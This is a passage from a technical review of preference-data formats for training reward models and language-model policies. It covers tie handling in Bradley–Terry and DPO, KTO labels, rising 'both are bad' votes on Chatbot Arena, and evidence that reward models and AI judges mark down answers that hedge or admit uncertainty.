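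Chen and colleagues also tested whether each model's scores could predict ties in new translation pairs, half of which were ties. The model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs identified 33% of the ties, compared with 72% for the model trained with the Rao–Kupper formula. However, accuracy on clear pairs was lower with Rao–Kupper, at 75% compared with 87%. Because its training data contained no ties, the DPO model gave almost every tie a preference probability close to 0 or 1.

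These results are from 2024, and all the ties were chosen using an automatic score. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes another version of DPO that accepts ties. In conference slides on the work with DPO, Chen adds a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 70.9% of them. It attempted each training problem eight times, and if all eight solutions were correct, two picked at random formed a tie. Chen reports that including these ties improved performance, and attributes this to the model staying able to solve problems it could solve before.

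Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the extra formula unnecessary for reward models. It adds a parameter to tune, and a reward model needs to capture the general direction of people's preferences, not predict how often they will call a tie. They keep the Bradley–Terry model and treat a tie as half a win for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did for "equally good" in 2017:

loss for a tie = −½ log P(B preferred to A) − ½ log P(A preferred to B).

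On average this is the same as flipping a coin, so it also gives a strength of 0.77 in the running example. Liu, Pan and colleagues would not call that a bias, because they assume that the average label equals the share of the population that prefers B, with each "same" counting as a half. Under that assumption, the true share is 68% and 0.77 is the correct score. The two papers agree on the arithmetic, but Liu, Ge and Zhu want the score to measure the difference behind the raters' verdicts, while Liu, Pan and colleagues want it to measure how the population would divide.

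To test the half-win method, Liu, Pan and colleagues trained two small reward models on 32,768 pairs and varied the proportion of ties. A much larger reward model supplied the labels, so this test used no human labels either. The table shows how often the trained models picked the better answer in pairs from the same dataset and in RewardBench, a separate test for reward models.

| Share of ties in training | Llama 3.2 1B, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
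|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

The number of pairs stayed the same, so each tie replaced a pair with a winner. Even with 75% ties, the models did slightly better on the same dataset than with none. On RewardBench, the results varied by not much more than they do between training runs. With only ties, training collapses because a model can satisfy every label by giving all answers the same score.

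A second experiment is better evidence for the tie option itself. Liu, Pan and colleagues labelled the same pairs with and without "same" as an option. Adding the option raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 80.2% for the Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the Gemma model.

Later work found that picking a tie's winner by coin flip can help a model generalize. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about an ICML paper on spurious correlations, addresses the problem that a model trained on preferences also learns to value features that merely accompany good answers. If correct answers in the data usually sound confident, for example, the model may come to value confidence. The proposed remedy is to collect pairs of equal value that differ in such features, and either label the winner at random or enter each pair twice with opposite winners.

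Random labels on equally good answers reduce a model's preference for one over the other. Suppose a model scores the more confident of two such answers higher by 2. A label favouring the confident answer widens this gap with a force of 0.12, and a label favouring the other narrows it with a force of 0.88, so over many ties the gap shrinks towards zero. This doesn't affect the value the model places on real quality, because the two answers don't differ in quality.

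The main experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to recommend one of two invented hotels. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number were almost perfectly correlated with which hotel was better. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data but only 64% of the time when the correlation was reversed. Adding ties equal to 30% of the data, chosen so that the irrelevant details differed sharply, raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87% and left accuracy on similar data at 92%. Ties without much contrast in those details raised accuracy on the reversed data to only 77%, so the benefit did not come only from having more data. Chen and colleagues' finding that performance fell after adding ties to DPO appears to conflict with this result, but they labelled the marginally better answer as the winner instead of picking one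 at random, and they didn't test what happens when a misleading correlation breaks.

The method has not yet been tested on real preference data or a large model. It could matter for abstention if raters reward a confident tone, because pairs of equally accurate answers that differ in tone would then be useful ties.

### Two excellent answers and two unacceptable ones

Both tie formulas depend only on the difference between the two scores. With θ = 3 or ν = 1, two answers that each score 4 tie half the time, and so do two answers that each score −4. The half-win method has the same limitation, since it only requires the scores to be equal. A tie between two careful abstentions therefore looks the same in the data as a tie between "1871" and "1874", whereas Rho and Lee's outside option distinguishes them.

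The limit affects behaviour as well as scores. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal DPO policy keeps the ratio between two tied answers' probabilities the same as in the starting model. That is sensible if both answers are good, but if both are invented dates, training preserves the starting model's mixture of inventions. If raters call a tie between "1871" and "I don't know", a model that abstained 10% of the time and otherwise answered "1871" will continue to do so. A tie therefore preserves what the model already did, even if the rater meant only that the choice was unimportant. The mathematics test avoided this problem by making ties only from problems on which all eight solutions were correct, though eight wrong solutions would also have been equal.

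A both-bad vote is also not always a tie, since one of the rejected answers may be much worse than the other. Treating it as one can change a result. Bakshi and colleagues applied Davidson's formula to the Arena data to estimate how much more lopsided votes are between versions of one model than between unrelated models, after accounting for the models' scores. The factor was 1.21 when they counted both-bad votes as ties and 1.43 when they counted only plain ties.

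Their data also contradict the assumption that a single θ or ν fits all pairs. Among pairs of models with similar score differences, different sizes of one model tied more often than unrelated models, and different versions did too in most cases. Bakshi and colleagues had to give related models a separate tie parameter, 1.40 times as large for versions of one model. Yet when visitors did pick a winner between two versions, the votes were more lopsided than the scores predicted. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that visitors compare near-copies only on the few details that differ. A tie can therefore reflect how similar two answers are as well as how good they are.

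Another way to give ties a fixed meaning is to put answers of known quality into the same set. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this in one part, which contains questions with several equally correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one. It also gets credit if the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

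Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6, "blue" 4.4 and the wrong answer "pink" 3.9. All the correct answers rank above the wrong one, but the lowest of them is only 0.5 above it, while the correct answers differ by up to 0.6. The score can therefore depend more on which correct colour the answer names than on whether the answer is correct, and a policy trained on these scores would drift towards "red" even though "green" and "blue" are equally correct. The test requires differences among correct answers to be small compared with the gap between correct and wrong ones, since identical scores would be unrealistic. It only covers ties among correct answers, so a reward model can score one wrong answer far above another without losing credit, as long as both stay well below the correct ones.

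### Ties, disagreement and raters who cannot tell

Suppose ten raters compare "1871" with "I don't know", and each answer wins five times. All ten may have found the answers equally useful and chosen at random. Five may have firmly preferred admitting ignorance while the other five wanted an attempt. Or perhaps nobody knew whether 1871 was right. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers equal strength in all three cases. A developer would want to leave the answers alone if they are equally useful, decide on a policy if raters want different things, and look up the date if raters didn't know it.

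A tie button helps with the first two, since raters who find the answers equal can say so and raters with firm opposing views will not press it. It helps less with raters who lack the knowledge to judge. Rao and Kupper's formula does describe such raters, since its threshold represents a judge's inability to perceive small differences. If θ rises from 3 to 10 while the scores stay at 2 and 1, ties rise from 42% to 75% of the verdicts. A local historian might have a θ close to 1 on the Aldermere question, and a rater without access to any records a very high one. A developer who fits a single θ for both will treat the second rater's ignorance as evidence that the answers are close. An "unable to compare" option, such as Christiano and colleagues offered, distinguishes ignorance from close answers. This option is most useful if the developer then sends the pair to someone who can check the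 facts.

Developers sometimes deliberately label disagreements as ties. In another translation test, Chen labelled a pair as a tie when automatic measures disagreed about which translation was better, and reports better results on all the measures. Treating disagreement as a tie is reasonable when the measures are imperfect estimates of the same quality, but harder to defend when raters disagree because they want different behaviour.

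Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this kind of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences* (ICML 2025), using two datasets that keep each rater's verdict. Raters' preferences diverged in more than 30% of the examples. The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped under underspecified tasks, style, refusals and annotation errors, and concluded that most of the disagreement was not error. Two categories involve refusals. In comply-versus-refuse pairs, one answer does what the user asked and the other declines, and raters disagree about whether declining was right. In refuse-versus-refuse pairs, both answers decline, and raters disagree about which does it better. A tie label would be wrong for both kinds of pair, because the raters do have preferences.

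Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models gave the preferred answer almost as large a lead when raters disagreed as when they agreed. The way the data is usually prepared makes this likely. If four raters split three to one and the developer records only the majority's choice, the training label is the same as for a unanimous vote. Recording all four votes would preserve the proportions, but a single score still couldn't show whether the raters all found the answers close or had strong, opposing preferences. The researchers also found that language models used as judges regularly pick a winner when people's preferences diverge.

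Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the model outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve, and each rater's score is a draw from that curve. The difference between two answers' scores then also has a distribution, and training matches it to the spread of verdicts that raters gave, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

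The variance distinguishes a close pair of answers from a divisive one, even when a single score would be the same for both pairs. Suppose two answers have the same mean score and a rater calls a tie whenever the difference is smaller than 0.5. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the pair is close, and 68% of raters call a tie while 16% prefer each answer. If the standard deviation is 3, the pair is divisive, and only 13% call a tie while about 43% prefer each answer, many of them strongly.

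Zhang and colleagues measured the gain by testing how well each reward model distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. Models that predict distributions scored about 0.16 higher than ordinary reward models and were similarly accurate at picking the answer most raters preferred. The improvement is useful, but detection is still far from reliable.

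A developer can use such a model to find the requests on which raters disagree about refusing, and then write a rule for them or ask more people. But standard reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, and if the developer passes on only the mean, the policy learns nothing about the disagreement. Subtracting a penalty for high variance would steer the policy away from divisive answers, but when raters compare a refusal with a full answer, both may be divisive, and the developer still has to decide which one the model should give.

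## Do absolute ratings say more than comparisons?

A rater who sees only the answer "I don't know when Aldermere's first station opened" can still judge whether it is a good answer. This is an absolute rating, which judges one answer against a scale or standard. It shows how good the answer is, which comparisons don't. But the rating depends on the rater's standard, which rose month after month among visitors to Chatbot Arena.

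### Three absolute formats

The most familiar format is a numbered scale. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, raters marked each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, and on four more for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The helpfulness marks run from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). Developers then fit a reward model by regression, which means training it to predict the average mark with the loss

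loss = (predicted mark − average mark)².

If raters gave an answer 3 on average, the squared error is 0 for predicting 3, 1 for predicting 2, and 25 for predicting 8. Adding 5 to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but would make a regression model fit the ratings much worse. Regression therefore determines the level of the scores as well as the differences between them.

Absolute ratings let a rater score an abstention on its own, but the score depends on what the scale measures. The abstention about Aldermere makes no false claim but doesn't give the user a date, so a rater might reasonably give it 4 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness. A developer who trains on helpfulness alone would then treat it as a poor answer, perhaps worse than "1871" if nobody checked the year. A justified refusal has the same problem. Separate scales keep the two qualities apart until the developer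 has to combine them into one reward.

The second format is a single label, acceptable or unacceptable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed how to train a policy directly on such labels, which are cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each labelled answer, the method computes

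r = log [π(answer) / π₀(answer)],

which measures how much more likely the answer is under the current policy than under the starting model. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the answers the current policy would give, so it measures how far the policy has drifted overall. The losses are

acceptable answer: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

unacceptable answer: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))].

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), β sets how quickly the loss levels off, and the two λs weight the two kinds of label. Training lowers the loss by making acceptable answers more likely, and unacceptable ones less likely, relative to the policy's overall drift.

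Suppose a rater labels the Aldermere abstention acceptable, and the starting model abstains 10% of the time and otherwise answers "1871". With β and both weights set to 1, the loss starts at 0.5 because r and z₀ are both 0. If the abstention rate rises to 20%, r becomes log 2, or 0.69, z₀ becomes 0.04, and the loss falls to 0.34. If the rater had labelled the abstention unacceptable, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.66.

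An approve-or-reject label lets a rater approve a refusal or an abstention without anyone writing a rival answer, and lets the rater reject both "1871" and "1874". But if the data contain only rejected dates, training can shift probability from them to another date, such as "1869", as easily as to "I don't know". The label also doesn't record which of two invented dates is closer to the correct one, or whether an approved abstention was excellent or barely tolerable.

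The weights give developers some control over the balance between errors. When there is one acceptable answer for every ten unacceptable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting each acceptable answer 10 to 15 times as heavily as each unacceptable one. They suggest giving the unacceptable answers more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones.

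The third format is the "both are bad" button on Chatbot Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd of users to follow one grading standard. They added "tie" and "both are bad" for visitors who were unsure. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the second button with a simple rule. If q_A and q_B are the qualities the voter perceives and t is the lowest quality the voter accepts, then

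the voter rejects both answers if max(q_A, q_B) < t.

Under this rule, a refusal that wins a vote must have been acceptable to the voter, but one that loses may have been acceptable too. The button also needs two answers, so voters can't use it to judge a refusal on its own.

### Why a losing answer may still be acceptable

Most public datasets contain comparisons, so developers who want to use KTO often have to derive the labels from them. In their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled the winner of each comparison desirable and the loser undesirable. They call this a naive assumption made for simplicity, and expect a more careful conversion to work better.

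Labels converted from comparisons are still relative. If "1871" beats "1874", the conversion labels an invented date desirable. If "I don't know when the station opened" beats "I have no reliable date for that", it labels a good abstention undesirable. The same abstention can receive opposite labels in two pairs, depending on the response it is compared with.

This affects how to read KTO's otherwise impressive results. KTO matched or outperformed DPO on language models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO on the same data. With another model, KTO still beat DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable answers. KTO also did better when they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed the pairs and 72% of the data.

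These experiments show that the KTO loss is a good way to train a policy. But even in the test with one answer per prompt, each label came from comparing the answer with another one, which the researchers then removed. So the experiments don't measure what a developer would gain from asking raters whether an answer is acceptable, and none of them tests abstention. Developers have since applied the method to factual accuracy, as *MR-Align* (2025) does for models that reason at length before answering. Whether such training rewards honest abstentions depends on who decides whether they are acceptable and what rule they use.

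Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a constant which comparisons can't determine affects how far each answer lies above or below a fixed reference point. So knowing people's preferences perfectly is not enough to know how satisfied they would be.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

To compare the formats fairly, a developer needs both ratings and preferences for the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for HelpSteer2 in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five raters saw each prompt with two answers. They rated each answer on the five scales, then chose one of the six grades of preference that HelpSteer3-Preference also uses and wrote a justification. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted raters to look closely at small differences.

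Raters could also choose "Neither response is valid". The guidelines give the example of a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer is 8 pm and the other is 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on the season. The researchers set the "neither" votes aside and averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair. They then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three verdicts were far apart and another 22% on which the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

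They then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The safety part of the test pairs a refusal with a compliant answer to an unsafe request.

| Training | RewardBench overall | Safety part |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness marks | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 | 90.5 |
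| Comparisons, loss weighted by grade | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Regression first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Weighted comparisons first, then regression | 92.2 | 91.5 |

The weighted loss multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". When comparisons included this strength of preference, they did about as well as ratings. Using both gave the best result. Extrapolating the change in the network's weights then raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1.

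The differences are small, and the researchers reported whichever saved version of each model scored highest on RewardBench, so a gap of half a point means little. The safety results are also indirect evidence about refusals, because the HelpSteer2 data contain no unsafe requests. More importantly, RewardBench does not measure whether a rating is at the right level, which is supposed to be the main advantage of ratings over comparisons. A reward model that rated every terrible answer 4 and every slightly less terrible one 5 could get full marks.

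When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale has wide steps, so two answers rated 3 can differ in ways that the ratings miss but a rater notices when they are side by side. For example, two abstentions might both deserve a 3, though one also tells the user that the county archive keeps railway timetables. Some of these preferences may come from a rule in the guidelines, which told raters to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers even if they didn't differ in quality.

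Conversion also fails in the other direction, from marks to comparisons. When the researchers replaced the real comparisons with pairs derived from the marks, the second stage of training gave 92.9, no better than the 93.0 from regression alone. The derived pairs lacked the extra detail because a difference between two marks omits preferences that raters didn't express on the scale.

When a reward model is trained on ratings and then on comparisons, its scores can lose their stated meaning, and its RewardBench result does not show this. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, and each has a stated meaning. The best combined model started from that regression model, but after training on comparisons its scores on RewardBench answers ran from −33.5 to 2.7. An answer that scored −15 was about as likely to be the better one of its pair as the worse one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues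 therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data by a fixed threshold. A developer who wants both a good ranking and scores that are meaningful on their own has to keep using the rating loss during the second stage, or keep two reward models. Dai and colleagues kept both kinds of training in one model when they trained their cost model for harmful answers on safety labels and rankings together.

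### A rising standard on Chatbot Arena

A threshold is useful only if it means the same thing from one month to the next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts. Because models usually change over time, they kept only pairs drawn from 33 dated versions that companies publish as unchanging and 73 models with published weights. These 2,231 pairs received 1,260,967 blind votes between May 2023 and August 2024.

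The researchers estimated that the share of "both are bad" votes within each pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed flat.

The ranking was much steadier. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model won about two-thirds. In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes, that share had no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13), while "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share had fallen by up to 9.4 points during 2023 before it levelled off, though those early months had few votes and a small set of early models. The evidence for steady comparisons therefore comes mainly from the seven and a half months of 2024 data.

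In the outside-option model, where rejecting both answers scores 0, the rise in the fourteen pairs would occur if every answer's score fell by about 0.5. An answer that scored 0.3 in the earlier period would then score −0.2 and count as unacceptable, even though the answer itself had not changed. Because both answers in a pair lose the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, which is consistent with the flat ranking.

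Other things besides the voters' standard could have changed. Visitors may have asked harder questions, companies may have altered how they ran a supposedly fixed model, and Arena changed its website. Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the estimate under conditions that limit the effect of each change.

| Votes or controls | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 |
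| Controls for language, difficulty, type of task and conversation length | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single message | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between any two changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

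The rise remained in every case. The estimated rejection rate rose at some of the eleven major changes to the voting page and fell at others. These shifts averaged 1.6 points in size, about the same as on comparison dates at least ten days from any major change, and the only two significant ones were falls. Changes in the prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation, because the public log doesn't include their text. The closest test used prompts that recur often on the site and found a rise of 1.61 points a month, but from so few votes that the result could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter about 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. That figure depends on how much they assume a full description of the prompts could explain, and more generous assumptions lower it to about 3.

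The last two rows of the table concern who became stricter. Voters whom the researchers tracked for at least a month, using an identifier based on their network address, rejected more answers over time, so a change in who was voting can't explain the whole increase in strictness. People who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make voters harsher, so a brief contrast effect is an unlikely cause.

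The average model on the site in August 2024 would have beaten the average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, but visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). Chen, Zheng and Zhu's explanation is that people get used to better AI and expect more from every model. This is plausible, but the models improved so steadily that the data can't separate their progress from anything else that grew over the same months. For example, visitors may have kept the same standard and become better at spotting mistakes.

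In the study's log, visitors rejected both answers more often when a model had refused. Leaving out the votes flagged as involving a refusal lowers the average rejection rate from 17.1% to 16.6%, and the vote counts imply a rate of roughly 27% among the flagged votes. The log doesn't show whether the request was harmful, whether both models refused, or which answer annoyed the visitor. Refusals don't explain the drift, since the rate still rose by 1.60 percentage points a month without them.

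### Correcting for the drift

The drift was similar across models, so one can measure it on some models and subtract it from others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did this for 18 fixed models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in rejections using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results.

For example, suppose visitors reject both answers in 15% of a customer-service model's comparisons in January and 22% in June. Over the same months, the rejection rate for a reference set of unchanged models rises from 12% to 18%. Six points of the seven-point increase then come from a change in the voters' standard, and one point needs an explanation specific to the customer-service model.

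Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, by an average of 1.40 points a month. Afterwards the average was 0.19 points, and four models still had a significant trend, three upwards and one downwards. So the method removes most of the shared drift but doesn't guarantee a correct result for each model.

A developer collecting labels for training can use a stricter version, a fixed set of prompts with saved answers, which the researchers also suggest. This keeps both the prompts and the answers constant, whereas fixed models still receive new prompts every month. The set could include a justified refusal, an over-refusal, an honest abstention and an invented date, mixed into each new batch of work. If raters approved the saved abstention 80% of the time in spring and 60% in autumn, the developer would know not to treat the two batches as equivalent.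 Several kinds of answer are needed because the Arena study measured one overall trend, and people's tolerance for "I don't know" may change differently from their tolerance for clumsy prose.

Sometimes the developer should not correct for the drift. If people now reasonably expect an assistant to look up a railway date, an abstention that was acceptable in 2023 may deserve rejection today. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend reporting one measure based on a fixed standard and another based on the current standard.

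### How the leaderboard counts a rejection

Arena's public ranking uses almost none of this information. Arena's *FAQ* says that Arena computes Bradley–Terry ratings using only votes cast while the models are anonymous. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, fits the Bradley–Terry model to a column that records each vote's winner. That model has no outcome for "both are bad", so anyone who fits it has to convert those votes into something else.

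The usual conversion is a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, describe how Arena's updating formula handles one. After each vote a model's rating changes by

η · (result − expected result),

where η sets the size of the step and the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used the same half-win rule for their own ratings, for ties and "both are bad" votes alike. If two equally rated models both invent a date and the visitor rejects both, the expected result is also ½ and neither rating changes. If one model was the favourite, it loses points and the other gains the same number for an answer that the visitor called bad.

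Half-win counting also lets the drifting standard affect the ratings. Suppose, close to the study's averages, that 64% of the votes on a pair name a winner, the stronger model gets two-thirds of those, and the other 36% are ties or rejections. Half-win counting then puts the stronger model 75 points ahead on Arena's chess-style scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. If rejections rise by 14 percentage points at the expense of votes for a winner, as they did in 2024, the lead shrinks to 58 points. Counting only the votes that name a winner would give a lead of 120 points in both cases. The choice hardly affects the order of the models, since the researchers' ratings with and without draws had a correlation of 0.999.

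Tang and colleagues found that skipping the updates for draws made ratings slightly better at predicting later votes, by 0.5% to 3% on average depending on the rating system. Draws were more common on very easy questions and on questions with an objective answer, and had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were. The researchers attribute this to both models succeeding on easy questions. That explanation can't apply to "both are bad" votes, which their analysis doesn't separate from other draws. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* instead gives a rejection of both answers the value 0, the same as a loss.

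### When the level is worth its drift

A developer who only wants to rank answers to the same prompt can reasonably rely on comparisons. They capture differences that a five-point scale misses, and a general change in strictness doesn't affect which answer wins. But comparisons also depend on context. Bakshi and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. The steady result on Arena concerns which model wins overall, so voters' preference between an abstention and a guess could have changed without altering the models' average results.

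Decisions that need a threshold require ratings or labels. How much these are likely to drift depends on who gives them. Arena's voters are volunteers with no written standard, and they voted over sixteen months. Trained raters who follow guidelines for a few weeks should drift less, though pooling their labels with a batch from two years earlier would reintroduce drift.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend collecting a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability for every comparison. If raters apply the second question to each answer, they can record whether an abstention that beat a guess was also acceptable. The extra question takes a few seconds, but it doesn't remove the rater's bias. Someone who dislikes hearing "I don't know" can mark an honest abstention unacceptable as easily as they can choose a guess over it.

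## Are answers that admit uncertainty marked down?

Most of the evidence on how people and models judge uncertain answers concerns hedged answers, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1871". Researchers compare these with plain answers ("It was 1871") and emphatic ones ("I'm certain it was 1871"). Reward models clearly score hedged answers lower, and so do most AI judges. The evidence that people do the same is much weaker.

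### Human raters

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched for hedged and emphatic phrases in four preference datasets covering web-based answers, summaries, dialogues and synthetic instructions. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In head-to-head comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so raters did not favour emphasis.

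Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty. But the effect is small. By their counts, raters chose the text with a hedge about 47% of the time. Hedged and emphatic texts both lost to plain ones by 9%, so the evidence that raters treat hedging and emphasis differently is mainly the 8% gap between those two.

The counts don't control for accuracy, and hedged answers may have been wrong more often. In another part of the study, nine language models from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions, mostly under instructions to express their certainty. Their emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and their hedged answers 32%. A rater who cared only about accuracy would pick the right answer when just one was right and otherwise flip a coin. With those success rates, that rater would prefer a hedged answer to an emphatic one about 40% of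 the time. The hedged texts in the datasets won more often than that. The comparison is rough, because the datasets contain few multiple-choice answers, and a "perhaps" in a summary may come from the text being summarized. Still, lower accuracy could explain a gap this small even if raters don't dislike hedging.

Hedging can also make a correct answer less useful, because the reader has to check it. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply. They relied on the AI about 90% of the time after a plain or emphatic opening, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedged one.

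The most direct test would show people a hedged and a plain version of the same answer and ask which they prefer. Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* They gave people 100 answers with the reference answers and asked whether each was correct. Separate groups of three people judged the plain, emphatic and hedged versions, with accuracies of 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%. So hedging doesn't confuse people who can see the right answer. Raters who compare answers for training often don't have a reference answer, so they may rely on tone.

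A more recent study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), estimated how features of AI answers relate to what people reward. Its pooled estimate was 0.05 for "caution markers" and 1.58 for coherence. Caution can include warnings as well as hedges, so the result is only loosely about uncertainty, but it shows no sign of a strong general dislike of caution.

### Reward models

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that the open project OpenAssistant had trained on the four datasets. They gave it questions about the capitals of various countries and had it score reply openings such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

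Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that 99.7% of raters would choose the plain one. The raters' actual choices were close to even, with 47% for the hedged answer. With β = 1, a policy that starts out hedging 10% of the time would still hedge 9% of the time if its reward reflected those choices, but only 0.03% of the time with a gap of 5.89. The size of the gap may be unreliable, because the reward model was trained on texts very unlike openings without an answer. Still, the gap suggests that fitting a reward model can turn a slight preference against hedging into a strong penalty.

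Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on complete answers in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and attached random confidence scores to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy of an answer above the low-confidence copy, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without confidence scores.

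Those reward models are now old. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, four of them at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. They placed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They accept that a plain right answer should beat a hedged right one. Their ideal order is

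plain right ≥ hedged right ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong.

The reward models often did not score answers in this order. The table shows how much less often each model scored a right answer above an unhedged wrong one when the right answer was hedged. The last column gives the same figure after a correction described below.

| Reward model | Loss of accuracy from the hedge (points) | After correction |
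|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The first row is the model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. Its accuracy fell the least, partly because it was already low. In a separate test on mathematics problems, it did no better than chance even without hedges. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the ranking, scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time on the mathematics questions. It scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version 0.7% of the time. The one exception to the general pattern was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on a dataset of questions with plausible wrong answers.

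So strong open reward models still have this bias as of 2026, and there is no sign that better general accuracy has removed it. These tests don't cover the largest developers' private reward models.

### AI judges

Many developers now use a language model as the rater. Lee and colleagues tested five such judges on two tasks. In the first, the judge used a reference answer to decide whether another answer was correct. In the second, it had to pick the correct response to an instruction from a pair with one correct and one incorrect response. They used GPT-4o to add hedges and emphatic phrases, and people then checked that the wording was natural and that the facts had not changed.

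The table gives the judges' accuracy. The single-answer results cover correct answers originally written by GPT-4. In the pairs, the incorrect response is always plain, and the column headings describe the correct one.

| Judge | Single: plain | Single: emphatic | Single: hedged | Pair: plain | Pair: emphatic | Pair: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% |
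| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
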